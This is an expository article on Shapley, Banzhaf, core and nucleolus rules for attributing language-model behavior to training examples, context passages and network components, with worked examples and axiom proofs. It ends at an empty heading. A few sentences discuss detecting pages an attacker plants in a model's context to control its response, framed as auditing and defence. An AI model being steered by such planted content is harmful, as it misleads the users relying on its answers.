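# Shapley, Banzhaf and other cooperative-game solution concepts for attributing model behavior

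## How a question about model behavior becomes a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide what a group produces among its members. It starts from a function that gives every possible subgroup a number, usually the amount that the subgroup could produce by itself, and offers several rules for turning those numbers into one share per member. Lloyd Shapley published the best-known rule in 1953. John Banzhaf proposed another in the 1960s to measure power in voting bodies. Machine-learning researchers use these and some lesser-known rules to attribute model behavior, which means working out how much of a model's accuracy, or of one particular answer, comes from each training example, each document in the model's context, or each part of the network.

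Setting up a cooperative game means choosing the players, a way to remove a player, and the number to record afterwards. A player is any item that can receive credit or blame. A coalition is a subset S of the players, with all the others removed or masked. The value function v, which many machine-learning papers call the utility function, assigns each coalition a number v(S). The marginal contribution of player i to coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. A solution concept is a rule that takes the whole value function and returns one score per player or, in some cases, a set of acceptable score lists. Since n players form 2ⁿ coalitions, the computation needed for each v(S) largely determines how closely anyone can follow these rules in practice.

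### What the players are and what one evaluation costs

In data valuation, the players are training examples or whole datasets from different contributors. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, introduced the Banzhaf value to this problem with the usual value function, where v(S) is the held-out accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Each evaluation therefore requires a training run, and *Local Shapley* (2026) treats these runs as the largest part of the computation. To check their approximations against exact scores, Wang and Jia used a synthetic dataset of ten points, which already has 1,024 coalitions. Training a neural network also involves randomness, so two runs on the same S can produce different accuracies, and a reliable v(S) may require several runs.

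Removing passages of context takes much less computation. The context is the text a language model is given when it answers, such as a set of retrieved web pages. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that deletes some of the sentences and records the probability that the model would still produce its original response. The response already exists, so the model only has to score it, which takes a single inference pass per evaluation. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because the method fits a simple linear model to the results instead of evaluating every coalition.

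Other researchers measure the quality of a new answer. In *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI search results, the basic value function reruns the whole answering system on a subset of the sources and has a language model judge the new answer. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, do much the same for web pages whose owners might expect payment. Each coalition needs two model calls, one to answer the question and one to grade the answer, so a sample of 4,096 coalitions takes 8,192 calls. Their larger test questions come with 32 documents each, which form more than four billion coalitions.

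The choice between these two value functions changes what a passage's score means. With the probability of the original response, the score measures how strongly the passage pushed the model towards that response, whether or not it was correct. With a judged answer, the score measures how much the passage helps the model answer correctly. A misleading page can therefore have a high score under the first value function and a negative score under the second.

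The players can also be parts of the network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, argue that attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components is the same problem applied to different elements. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats the units of a trained network as players and estimates their Shapley values by disturbing many units at a time. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defines a far smaller game within a single attention head, a component of a language model that moves information from one position in the text to another. The players are the head's three input signals (the query, the key and the value), each of which can come from the original prompt or from a contrasting one. A coalition is the set of signals that come from the original prompt, so removing a player means replacing its signal with the one from the contrasting prompt.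 Three players form only eight coalitions, so exact scores are easy to compute.

Each evaluation of a component game requires running the trained model on the test prompts with some components disabled, but no retraining. Games over input features are similar. For example, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, evaluated all 32,768 coalitions of fifteen features in a model that forecasts retail orders.

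Removing components one at a time would take even less computation, but a group's effect can differ a good deal from the sum of its members' separate effects. Most solution concepts exist to account for this difference. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads behind a model's tendency to cooperate in strategic games. Silencing the five heads that attended most to the opponent's earlier moves shifted the measured output by only 0.041, while silencing one head alone shifted it by up to 0.072. For comparison, silencing all 32 heads in one layer shifted it by 0.220.

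### Rules that average marginal contributions

In a small game with three passages, someone asks a language model where a company's founder was born. Passage C names the founder, and passages A and B are biographies that each give the founder's birthplace. The model outputs the birthplace only if C is present with at least one of A and B. So v is 1 for {C, A}, {C, B} and {C, A, B}, and 0 for the other five coalitions, including {A, B}.

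The simplest score is leave-one-out. Writing N for the set of all players,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

It uses only the player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other players, with no averaging over coalitions. Removing C eliminates the output, so C scores 1. Removing only A or only B leaves the output intact because the other remains, so both score 0.

Leave-one-out is the extreme member of a family, the semivalues, which average a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition:

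$$\phi_i = w_0\, m_i(0) + w_1\, m_i(1) + \dots + w_{n-1}\, m_i(n-1).$$

Here m_i(k) is the plain average of player i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of k other players. The weights w_k are nonnegative and sum to 1.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) interprets this formula as a sampling procedure. Each draw picks a size k with probability w_k, picks a random coalition of that size from the other players, and records what player i adds to it. The semivalue is the average result over many draws. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size, k = n − 1.

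The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, w_k = 1/n, which comes to

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Sh}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

A player's Shapley value is also the average of what the player adds on arrival, over all the orders in which the players could arrive one by one. The three passages can arrive in six orders. In the order C, A, B, the output appears when A arrives, and in the order C, B, A, it appears when B arrives. In the other four, it appears when C arrives. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

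The Banzhaf value gives every coalition, instead of every size, the same weight:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Bz}} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all subsets of the other players, as if a fair coin decided whether each of them is present. For passage C, there are four such subsets: neither biography, A alone, B alone, or both. Adding C switches the output on in three of them, so C scores 3/4. Adding A switches the output on only when C is present and B is absent, which is one case in four, so A scores 1/4. By symmetry, B also scores 1/4.

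The Banzhaf scores add up to 1.25, although the three passages together produce an output worth only 1, because a coalition can add to more than one member's score. In each arrival order, exactly one passage turns the output on, so the Shapley values add up to 1. For each coalition that produces the output, the Banzhaf calculation counts every member whose removal would stop the output. Both members count in {C, A} and in {C, B}, but only C counts in {C, A, B}, which makes five counts worth 1/4 each. In other games the total can fall below the value of the full set. Dividing each score here by 1.25 gives the normalized Banzhaf scores, (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), which add up to 1 by construction.

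The weighted Banzhaf value replaces the fair coin with a biased one. Each other player is present with probability τ, and the score is the expected marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i^{\tau} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \tau^{|S|} (1-\tau)^{\,n-1-|S|} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

At τ = 1/2 this is the ordinary Banzhaf value, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches leave-one-out. In the passage game, C gets 2τ − τ² and each biography gets τ − τ².

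Beta Shapley averages over the bias of the coin as well, by drawing τ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Each coalition S then receives the weight

$$\frac{B(|S|+\beta,\; n-1-|S|+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. This is the weight that *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) gives, rewritten in terms of the size of S. A large α favors small coalitions and a large β favors large ones. With α = β = 1 every τ is equally likely and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe these semivalues in the same way, each by a probability distribution over τ, and they apply the description to training data, context passages and input features alike. Seen like this, a choice between Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out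 is a choice about how crowded the coalitions should be in which a player has to prove its worth.

### Rules that limit underpayment

The core and its relatives do not average anything. They start from a proposed list of scores x and look for coalitions with a grievance. Write x(S) for the total score of the members of S. The excess of S is v(S) − x(S), the amount by which the list under-credits that coalition. (The formulas assume v(∅) = 0. If the model does something even with every player absent, one first subtracts that baseline from every v(S).)

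The core is the set of score lists that share out exactly the total and leave no coalition short:

$$x(N) = v(N), \qquad x(S) \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N.$$

In the passage game, C and A can produce the output without B, so together they must receive at least 1. The total available is 1 and B cannot receive less than 0, so B gets exactly 0. By the same reasoning A gets 0, which leaves 1 for C, and the core contains only the list (1, 0, 0).

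Many games have no such list. Harris and colleagues note that when the value function takes only the values 0 and 1, the core is nonempty only if some player has a veto, meaning that no coalition succeeds without it. C has a veto in the passage game. If any two of the three passages sufficed instead, each pair's shares would have to add up to the whole amount, and no division could achieve this for all three pairs.

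The least core handles this case by making the largest excess as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon} \ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(N) = v(N), \quad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S \ne \emptyset, N.$$

In the any-two game, the least core gives each passage 1/3, so every pair receives 1/3 less than its value. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) uses this version, in which ε may be negative. Nagarajan et al. and Harris et al. require ε to be at least 0, so that the least core coincides with the core whenever the core is nonempty. Both versions return (1, 0, 0) for the passage game.

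The least core can contain very different lists of scores. Kera and colleagues give an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14. Two "distractors" add 5 each, but a bonus of 60 appears only when all four useful players are present and neither distractor is. The useful four are worth 100 by themselves, while all six together are worth only 50. The Shapley value gives each distractor +3, since a distractor helps in most coalitions, and gives the useful four a total that is 56 less than they could produce alone. The least core reduces the largest shortfall of any coalition to 30, and every list in it gives the two distractors a negative total. However, a standard solver happened to return a list that gave one distractor +5 and the other −25, although the two are interchangeable.

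Anyone who reports least-core scores therefore needs a further rule for picking one list. A common choice is the list with the smallest sum of squares, known as the egalitarian least core. Another is the nucleolus. It sorts the excesses of all coalitions from largest to smallest and minimizes the largest, then the second largest without making the largest worse, and so on:

$$\text{minimize } \bigl( e_{(1)}(x),\, e_{(2)}(x),\, e_{(3)}(x), \dots \bigr) \text{ in dictionary order, subject to } x(N) = v(N),$$

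where e₍₁₎(x) ≥ e₍₂₎(x) ≥ … are the sorted excesses. Strictly speaking this is the prenucleolus. The classical nucleolus also forbids giving any player less than it could produce alone, a condition that attribution papers tend to drop so that harmful players can have negative scores. In the six-player game both selection rules give each distractor −10. The egalitarian rule gives all four useful players the same 17.5, while the nucleolus keeps them in order, from 13.5 to 21.5.

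### Why the same three passages get different scores

| Rule | C | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, τ = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, τ = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 3/5 |
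| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 4 | 14/15 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 6/5 |
| Core, least core, nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These rows are all correct. Leave-one-out measures how this output would have changed if one passage had been missing, and removing A alone would have changed nothing. Its weakness is that A and B both score 0 even though deleting both destroys the output.

The core gives the same numbers, which can be explained through bargaining. If A demanded a share of 0.1, C could produce the output with B instead and split that 0.1 with B. Since A and B are perfect substitutes, competition between them reduces each one's share to zero. This reasoning makes sense when the players are passages whose owners could withdraw them, but it is an odd way to assign credit to attention heads.

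The Shapley value treats the output as a joint product and divides all of it among the passages. The two biographies receive 1/3 between them because one of them completes the answer in a third of the arrival orders. A raw Banzhaf score is the probability that a passage would be decisive if every combination of the other passages were equally likely. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because two passages can be decisive at the same time.

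Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the Shapley value and the prenucleolus coincide in every game where a coalition's value is a sum of effects of single players and pairs. In the passage game, C and A together produce 1, and so do C and B, so these pair effects would give the full set a value of 2. Its actual value is 1 because the two biographies are redundant. This correction of −1 involves all three passages at once, and it makes the Shapley value and the nucleolus differ.

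### Ranking, paying and assigning responsibility

People put these scores to different uses, and a property that is essential for one can be irrelevant for another.

When the purpose is to rank items, only the order of the scores matters. An engineer may want to keep the most valuable training examples, remove mislabeled ones, or cut a long context down to the useful parts. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as scoring every example and keeping the m highest. Banzhaf scores can be used for this even though they add up to 1.25, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order. Ties do matter, because they can hide the difference between useful and irrelevant items. If an irrelevant passage D is added to the game, leave-one-out and the core give biographies A and B the same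 score as D, 0, while Shapley and Banzhaf rank both biographies above D. An engineer who removes every passage with a leave-one-out score of 0 will delete both biographies and lose the answer. Shapley scores can also lead to bad selections. Tian and colleagues point out that near-identical examples have similarly high scores, so keeping the top scorers can fill the selection with duplicates.

When scores are used to divide a payment, their sizes matter as well as their order. If the owners of the three passages share $100, the Shapley value gives C about $67 and each biography about $17, while the core gives C everything. The raw Banzhaf scores would add up to $125, so the payer has to use the normalized scores, which give C $60 and each biography $20. Negative scores are also a problem because a platform can hardly charge the owner of a web page, and Harris and colleagues restrict every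 share to between 0 and 1. They chose the least core because it limits how far any group of creators can fall short of what the group could earn by itself. *MaxShapley* also addresses this kind of payment and uses the Shapley value as its standard of fairness.

Auditors want to know who or what is responsible, often for something that went wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use their scores to find passages that an attacker has planted in a context to control the response. They also distinguish finding the sources that caused a statement from finding the sources that support it. If a model misreads an accurate page and writes something false, the page caused the statement but doesn't support it.

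The passage game shows how much the scores in such a case depend on the rule. Let C be an honest page that the model needs to understand the question, and let A and B be two planted pages that carry the same lie. Leave-one-out gives A and B zero, because removing either one leaves the other to produce the same output, and it gives C the whole score. The core does the same. Shapley gives each planted page 1/6 and Banzhaf gives each 1/4, but both still score C highest. All of these rules measure what the output depended on, so an auditor who wants to find which pages are at fault has to look at what each page contains.

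## What the axioms guarantee and which ones an audit needs

Each list of scores for the passage game is correct under its own rule, so an auditor cannot choose among the lists by checking the arithmetic. Game theorists usually compare rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have in every game. A uniqueness theorem shows that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a particular set of axioms. Six axioms matter most for attribution.

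| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Two players that add the same amount to every coalition of the others have equal scores. | Biographies A and B are interchangeable, so they score the same. |
| Null player | A player that never changes the value of a coalition scores 0. | An attention head with no effect in any combination scores 0. |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate scores. | A document's score for average accuracy on 1,000 questions is the average of its 1,000 separate scores. |
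| Monotonicity | A player that never lowers the value of a coalition cannot score below 0, and one that never raises it cannot score above 0. | A training example that never reduces accuracy cannot have a negative score. |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). | If the context raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the passages' scores add up to 0.8. |
| 2-efficiency | Two players that merge into one receive exactly the sum of their former scores. | Two publishers who register their archives as one source earn the same as before. |

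Papers state the null player axiom in weaker and stronger forms. The dummy player axiom also covers a player that adds the same amount c to every coalition, and requires that player's score to be c. Li and colleagues use a stronger version, which they call consistency, that also requires all other scores to stay the same when such a player is added. An audit needs this last requirement because without it, someone could shift the scores of the real sources by adding documents that have no effect on the model.

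### How a few axioms single out one rule

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule with symmetry, the null player property, linearity and efficiency. His proof uses unanimity games. For a group of players T, the unanimity game u_T has the value 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, with weights Δ(T) called Harsanyi dividends. Players outside T are null players in u_T, so they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency sets each score to 1/|T|. Linearity then determines the scores in every other game.

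Van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, writes both main values in terms of these dividends:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Sh}} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \phi_i^{\mathrm{Bz}} = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The passage game equals u_{CA} + u_{CB} − u_{CAB}. Biography A therefore gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 under Shapley and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 under Banzhaf, as before. The two rules agree on effects that involve one or two players and disagree on those that involve three or more. When ten players are all necessary for an effect, Shapley gives each 1/10 of it and Banzhaf gives each 1/512.

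Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber showed in 1981 what remains when efficiency is no longer an axiom. The rules with symmetry, linearity, monotonicity and consistency are exactly the semivalues, and each one corresponds to a probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_i^{\mu} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left( \int_0^1 t^{|S|} (1-t)^{\,n-1-|S|} \, d\mu(t) \right) \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

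As in the weighted Banzhaf value, t is the probability that each other player is present. Consistency is why the same distribution works for games of every size. Adding an irrelevant passage D turns each old coalition S into two, S itself and S with D. The other passages' scores stay the same only if the weights of these two coalitions add up to the old weight of S. The weights in the formula do, because (1 − t) + t = 1.

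Monotonicity rules out negative weights. Without it, a rule for two players could double what a player adds alone, subtract what it adds to the other player, and still satisfy symmetry, linearity and the dummy player property. If an answer needs two passages together, this rule gives each of them −1, although neither ever does harm.

Adding either efficiency or 2-efficiency narrows the semivalues to a single rule. In a unanimity game with k necessary players, each of them makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are present, so its semivalue is the average of t^{k−1} under μ. Efficiency requires the k scores to add up to 1, so this average must be 1/k for every k. Only the uniform distribution has these averages, and it gives the Shapley value. Under 2-efficiency, when two players merge, the merged player's score must equal the sum of their separate scores. Merging two necessary players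 leaves k − 1, so the average of t^{k−2} must be twice the average of t^{k−1}, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Only a distribution with all its weight on t = 1/2 has these averages, and it gives the Banzhaf value.

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) introduced an axiom about merging players. One of its theorems combines symmetry, additivity and the dummy player property with a condition weaker than 2-efficiency, that merging two players never lowers their total score. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) explains why the weaker condition is enough. An additive rule gives the game −v the negatives of its scores for v, so if merging raised the total in v, it would lower the total in −v. The condition rules this out, so merging must leave the total unchanged, as 2-efficiency requires.

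The same reasoning applies to the Shapley value, which is additive but not 2-efficient, so merging two players must raise their combined score in some games and lower it in others. In the passage game, merging A and B raises their combined Shapley score from 1/3 to 1/2. If the output requires all three passages, merging A and B lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2.

*On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (Nowak, 1997) replaced linearity with marginality, the condition that a player's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. H. P. Young had done the same for the Shapley value in 1985, with efficiency in place of 2-efficiency. Casajus later proved that the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency alone determine the Banzhaf value uniquely.

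The passage game shows how merging can determine every score. If A and B merge, the two remaining players are both necessary and each gets 1/2, so the scores of A and B must total 1/2. If C and A merge, the merged player produces the output by itself and B is irrelevant, so the scores of C and A must total 1. Likewise, the scores of C and B must total 1. The only solution is 3/4 for C and 1/4 for each biography, which are the raw Banzhaf scores. Casajus derives the equal split between two necessary players from the same two axioms, without assuming symmetry, by building larger games in which players can merge in several ways.

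### Why efficiency and neutrality to collusion conflict

An auditor who expects contributors to manipulate their registrations might want scores that add up to the total and give nobody a reason to merge. No rule with the dummy player property can do both. By Casajus's theorem, the only such rule that gives nobody a reason to merge is the Banzhaf value, and its scores do not add up to the total.

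Van den Brink (2012) proved in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* that no rule can satisfy all three of efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null player property. Collusion neutrality means that two players cannot change their combined score by agreeing to act as one. Unlike a merger, collusion leaves both players in the game. In van den Brink's version, each colluding player contributes only when the other is present. Cho and Ju (2016) proved in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* that the impossibility also holds for inclusive collusion, in which either player's presence brings in whatever the other can contribute.

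Their proof is short enough to work through with three passages, A, B and C. Suppose a rule has all three properties. In the game AC, the output appears exactly when A and C are both present, so B is irrelevant. The games AB, BC and ABC are defined in the same way. If A and B collude in AC, B can supply whatever A supplied, so the output appears when C is present with at least one of A and B. This is the passage game. The same collusion also turns BC and ABC into the passage game, so A and B must have the same combined score in AC, BC and ABC.

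Since B scores 0 in AC and A scores 0 in BC, A's score in AC equals B's score in BC. Collusion between A and C gives a matching equation for AB and BC, and collusion between B and C gives one for AB and AC. The scores in each of these games also add up to 1, so each necessary passage must score 1/2. Every pair of passages therefore has a combined score of 1/2 in ABC. The three pairs add up to 3/2, which counts each passage twice, so the three scores total 3/4, while efficiency requires 1. The raw Banzhaf value also totals 3/4, since it gives each passage 1/4.

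Giving up the null player property does not help an audit. According to van den Brink, the only rule with efficiency, collusion neutrality and symmetry is equal division, which gives every player v(N)/n regardless of what it contributes. Contributors can manipulate even this rule by changing the list of players. If two of ten contributors register as one, their combined share falls from 2/10 to 1/9, while a contributor who registers under two identities gets a larger share.

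The conflict can disappear when only some players are able to collude. Cho and Ju place the players in a network and let a group collude only if links inside the group connect all its members. They show that efficiency, the null player property and neutrality to inclusive collusion are compatible exactly when the network is a tree, which is a connected network with no loops. For the kind of collusion that van den Brink studied, the network must be a line.

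The rules that work on a tree are the hierarchical solutions. Each one makes one player the root and gives every player the value of its own branch minus the values of the smaller branches below it. If the network links C to A and C to B but not A to B, every choice of root gives C the whole score of 1 in the passage game. This result depends on A and B being unable to collude without C, which an auditor could rarely establish about the owners of web pages, since they can contact one another.

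### When scores have to add up

Wang and Jia give two reasons for dropping the efficiency axiom in data valuation. First, held-out accuracy is not an amount of money, so the scores don't have to add up to it. Second, many applications, such as finding mislabeled examples, need only a ranking. Li and colleagues agree that rankings often don't require efficiency.

Requiring efficiency can change a ranking, which rescaling the scores cannot do. Among semivalues, efficiency forces μ to be uniform and so determines how much small and large coalitions count. Suppose four passages add 1 to the value only when all four are present, while a fifth passage always adds 0.2. The Shapley value gives each of the four 1/4 and ranks them above the fifth. The Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/8 and ranks them below it. An auditor who drops efficiency therefore has to choose between such rankings on other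 grounds.

Normalized Banzhaf scores add up to a fixed total, as payments require, but they violate other axioms because the rescaling factor depends on the whole game. If A and B merge in the passage game, their combined normalized score rises from 2/5 to 1/2, although their combined raw score stays at 1/2. Normalized scores also violate the dummy player property. If the game gains a passage D that contributes exactly 1 to every coalition, the full set is worth 2, but the raw Banzhaf scores total 2.25. Rescaling them to 2 reduces D's score from 1 to 8/9.

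Efficiency also gives an auditor a simple way to check somebody else's report. The auditor measures the value of the full set and the empty set, which takes two evaluations, or a few more if the results are noisy. If the reported Shapley scores do not add up to the difference between the two values, the list is incomplete or some of the scores are wrong. A correct total is much weaker evidence that the scores are right, because individual errors can cancel out. Raw Banzhaf scores cannot be checked this way, because their correct total depends on the values of all the coalitions.

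### What linearity provides and what it costs

Linearity makes large audits manageable. An auditor who wants to explain a model's average accuracy on 1,000 questions can score the documents for each question separately and average the results. The auditor can then reuse the per-question scores for any subset of the questions or any new weighting of them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this convenience but argue that linearity can produce bad rankings. They judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which is calculated by adding players in ranked order, recording the coalition's value after each addition, and summing these values. The AUC is higher when useful players come early. With n players there are n! possible orders, so finding the best one is generally hard. It is easy if the game is additive, meaning that each player i contributes a fixed amount x_i whoever else is present, because the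 best order then runs from the largest x_i to the smallest.

Semivalues rank players as if the game were additive. Li and colleagues show that a semivalue gives the same ranking as the solution x of a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{x,\,b} \sum_{\emptyset \ne S \ne N} p(|S|) \Bigl( v(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \Bigr)^2, \qquad p(s) = \int_0^1 t^{\,s-1}(1-t)^{\,n-1-s}\, d\mu(t).$$

The sum b + Σx_i is the best additive approximation of v(S), and the semivalue differs from x only by the same constant for every player. For the Banzhaf value, all the weights p(s) are equal. The Shapley value puts much more weight on very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

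The Banzhaf value has an even simpler version of this result. Fitting an additive game to all 2ⁿ coalitions with equal weight gives coefficients that are exactly the Banzhaf scores. In the passage game, the fit has a constant term b = −1/4 and scores of 3/4 for C and 1/4 for each of the others. Because the game is not additive, even the best additive fit gets some values wrong. It predicts 1/2 for C alone, where the true value is 0, and 3/4 for C and A together, where the true value is 1.

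A ranking can fail when the approximation misses a large part of the game. Suppose three passages independently contribute 3, 2 and 1. Then suppose passages 1 and 2 also conflict, so that a coalition is worth 10 more whenever it contains exactly one of them. The Shapley scores remain 3, 2 and 1, because the conflict adds 10 to each of these passages' contributions when the other is absent and subtracts 10 when it is present, and the two effects average to zero. Adding passages in order of score (1, 2, 3) gives an inclusion AUC of 13 + 5 + 6 = 24. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 13 + 14 + 6 = 33, because it delays adding the second conflicting passage.

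Li and colleagues prove that this can happen with any original game that has three or more players. One can divide the possible orders into at least two groups so that, for any original game and any of the groups, there is a second game that moves all the best orders into that group when added to the original, without changing any Shapley score. They prove only that such games exist and do not estimate how often real models behave like them. In the three-passage example, the Banzhaf scores do not change either.

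Li and colleagues' second argument concerns adding games. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best of all 24 orders. It is 4, 3, 2, 1 in one game and 1, 2, 3, 4 in the other. When they add the two games, the Shapley ranking becomes 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst order for the sum. Its inclusion AUC is −30, while the best order reaches 0 and the two original rankings would have given −9 and −13. They found the example immediately by random search and report that there are many others.

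The example shows that scores which rank well on separate questions may not rank well on their average. It is weaker evidence against linearity in general, because calculating the Shapley value directly from the summed game gives the same bad ranking, so adding the scores introduced no new error. The Banzhaf value is also linear, and on the summed game it ranks players 1 and 3 jointly ahead of players 2 and 4. This gives an inclusion AUC between −7 and −2, depending on how ties are broken, which is much closer to the best possible result. Banzhaf will do worse on some other games.

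### What the egalitarian least core gives up

Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core, the list of scores in the least core with the smallest sum of squares, satisfies consistency, symmetry, monotonicity and efficiency, and lacks only linearity. Minimizing the sum of squares ensures symmetry. If two interchangeable players had different scores, replacing both scores with their average would reduce the sum of squares without raising any coalition's shortfall above the previous maximum, so the original list could not have been selected.

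In a game where two players are worth −1 and −2 alone and 0 together, the egalitarian least core gives both players 0, while the Shapley value gives them 1/2 and −1/2. A linear rule with symmetry, consistency and efficiency would have to be the Shapley value, so the egalitarian least core cannot be linear.

These results hold for the version of the least core in which the largest shortfall ε must be at least 0. If ε may be negative, the same two players get 1/2 and −1/2. Adding a null player then changes their scores to 0 and 0, because ε cannot fall below 0 when a null player is present. An irrelevant document can therefore change the other documents' scores, so consistency fails. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) recommends the core as a complement to Shapley values for explaining predictions, but it defines the core so that every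 score must be at least 0. Under that definition, a document that lowers accuracy by the same amount in every coalition cannot receive the negative score that the dummy player axiom requires.

By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and marginality. The egalitarian least core is a different rule that satisfies the first two, so it has the further drawback of violating marginality. It can change a player's score even when what the player adds to every coalition stays the same.

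For example, suppose we replace biography B in the passage game with a page that makes the model withhold the birthplace. The output then appears only when A and C are present without the new B. Biography A still adds 1 to C alone and 0 to every other coalition, so its Shapley score remains 1/6 and its Banzhaf score remains 1/4. Its egalitarian least-core score, however, rises from 0 to 1/4, because C no longer has a substitute for A. A payment scheme may reasonably take this change in bargaining position into account, but the higher score is harder to justify in an audit of what A itself contributed.

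### Games that the scores cannot tell apart

All these rules reduce 2ⁿ coalition values to n scores, so under each rule many different games get the same scores. For the Shapley value, the lost information is exactly the space of games in which every player scores 0. This space has 2ⁿ − n dimensions, which for ten players is 1,014 out of 1,024. Li and colleagues build it from simple games. One gives every coalition the same value. Each of the others is defined by a group T of two or more players, and its value is 1 when exactly one member of T is present and 0 otherwise. The conflict between passages 1 and 2 was a game of this second kind, multiplied by ten.

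This space has the same dimension for every semivalue. Li and colleagues blame its size on linearity, but nonlinear rules whose scores vary continuously with v must also give some different games the same scores, because no continuous one-to-one map exists from a space of 2ⁿ dimensions to one of n. Nonlinear rules do change which games share scores, which can help on a particular task. In Li and colleagues' ranking experiments, nonlinear rules tended to do better, though none was best on every dataset.

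Li and colleagues propose a nonlinear rule that minimizes the largest error of an additive approximation, and one of their proofs contains a useful test case. Player 1 alone is worth 4, and players 2 and 3 alone are worth 3 each. Players 2 and 3 together are worth 4, as are all three together, and the pairs that include player 1 are each worth t. The nonlinear rule gives the scores (2, 1, 1) for every t from 3 to 5. The Shapley value changes with t, giving each player 4/3 at t = 3 and reaching (2, 1, 1) only at t = 5.

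The egalitarian least core loses even more information here, giving (2, 1, 1) for every t up to 5. The scores depend only on the coalitions with the largest shortfall, so lowering the value of a coalition that already receives at least its value doesn't change them. If players 1 and 2 were two documents that made the model fail whenever it read them together, the scores would not show it.

Efficiency can hide what happens in the smaller coalitions, most clearly when all the players are interchangeable. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must then divide v(N) − v(∅) equally among the players, whatever the values of the smaller coalitions. The table below gives each passage's score in five games with three interchangeable passages.

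| The output appears when | Shapley and egalitarian least core | Raw Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three are present | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| at least one is present | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| at least two are present | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| an odd number are present | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly one is present | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

If all three passages are necessary, removing any one prevents the output, but if any one passage is enough, an auditor has to remove all three. The Shapley value, the egalitarian least core and the Banzhaf value each give the same scores in both cases. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but it cannot distinguish a passage that is sufficient by itself from one that has no effect. An auditor can test whether removing a source would stop a harmful output by evaluating the full set without it, and whether the source is sufficient by evaluating it alone.

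## What weighted voting shows about measuring power

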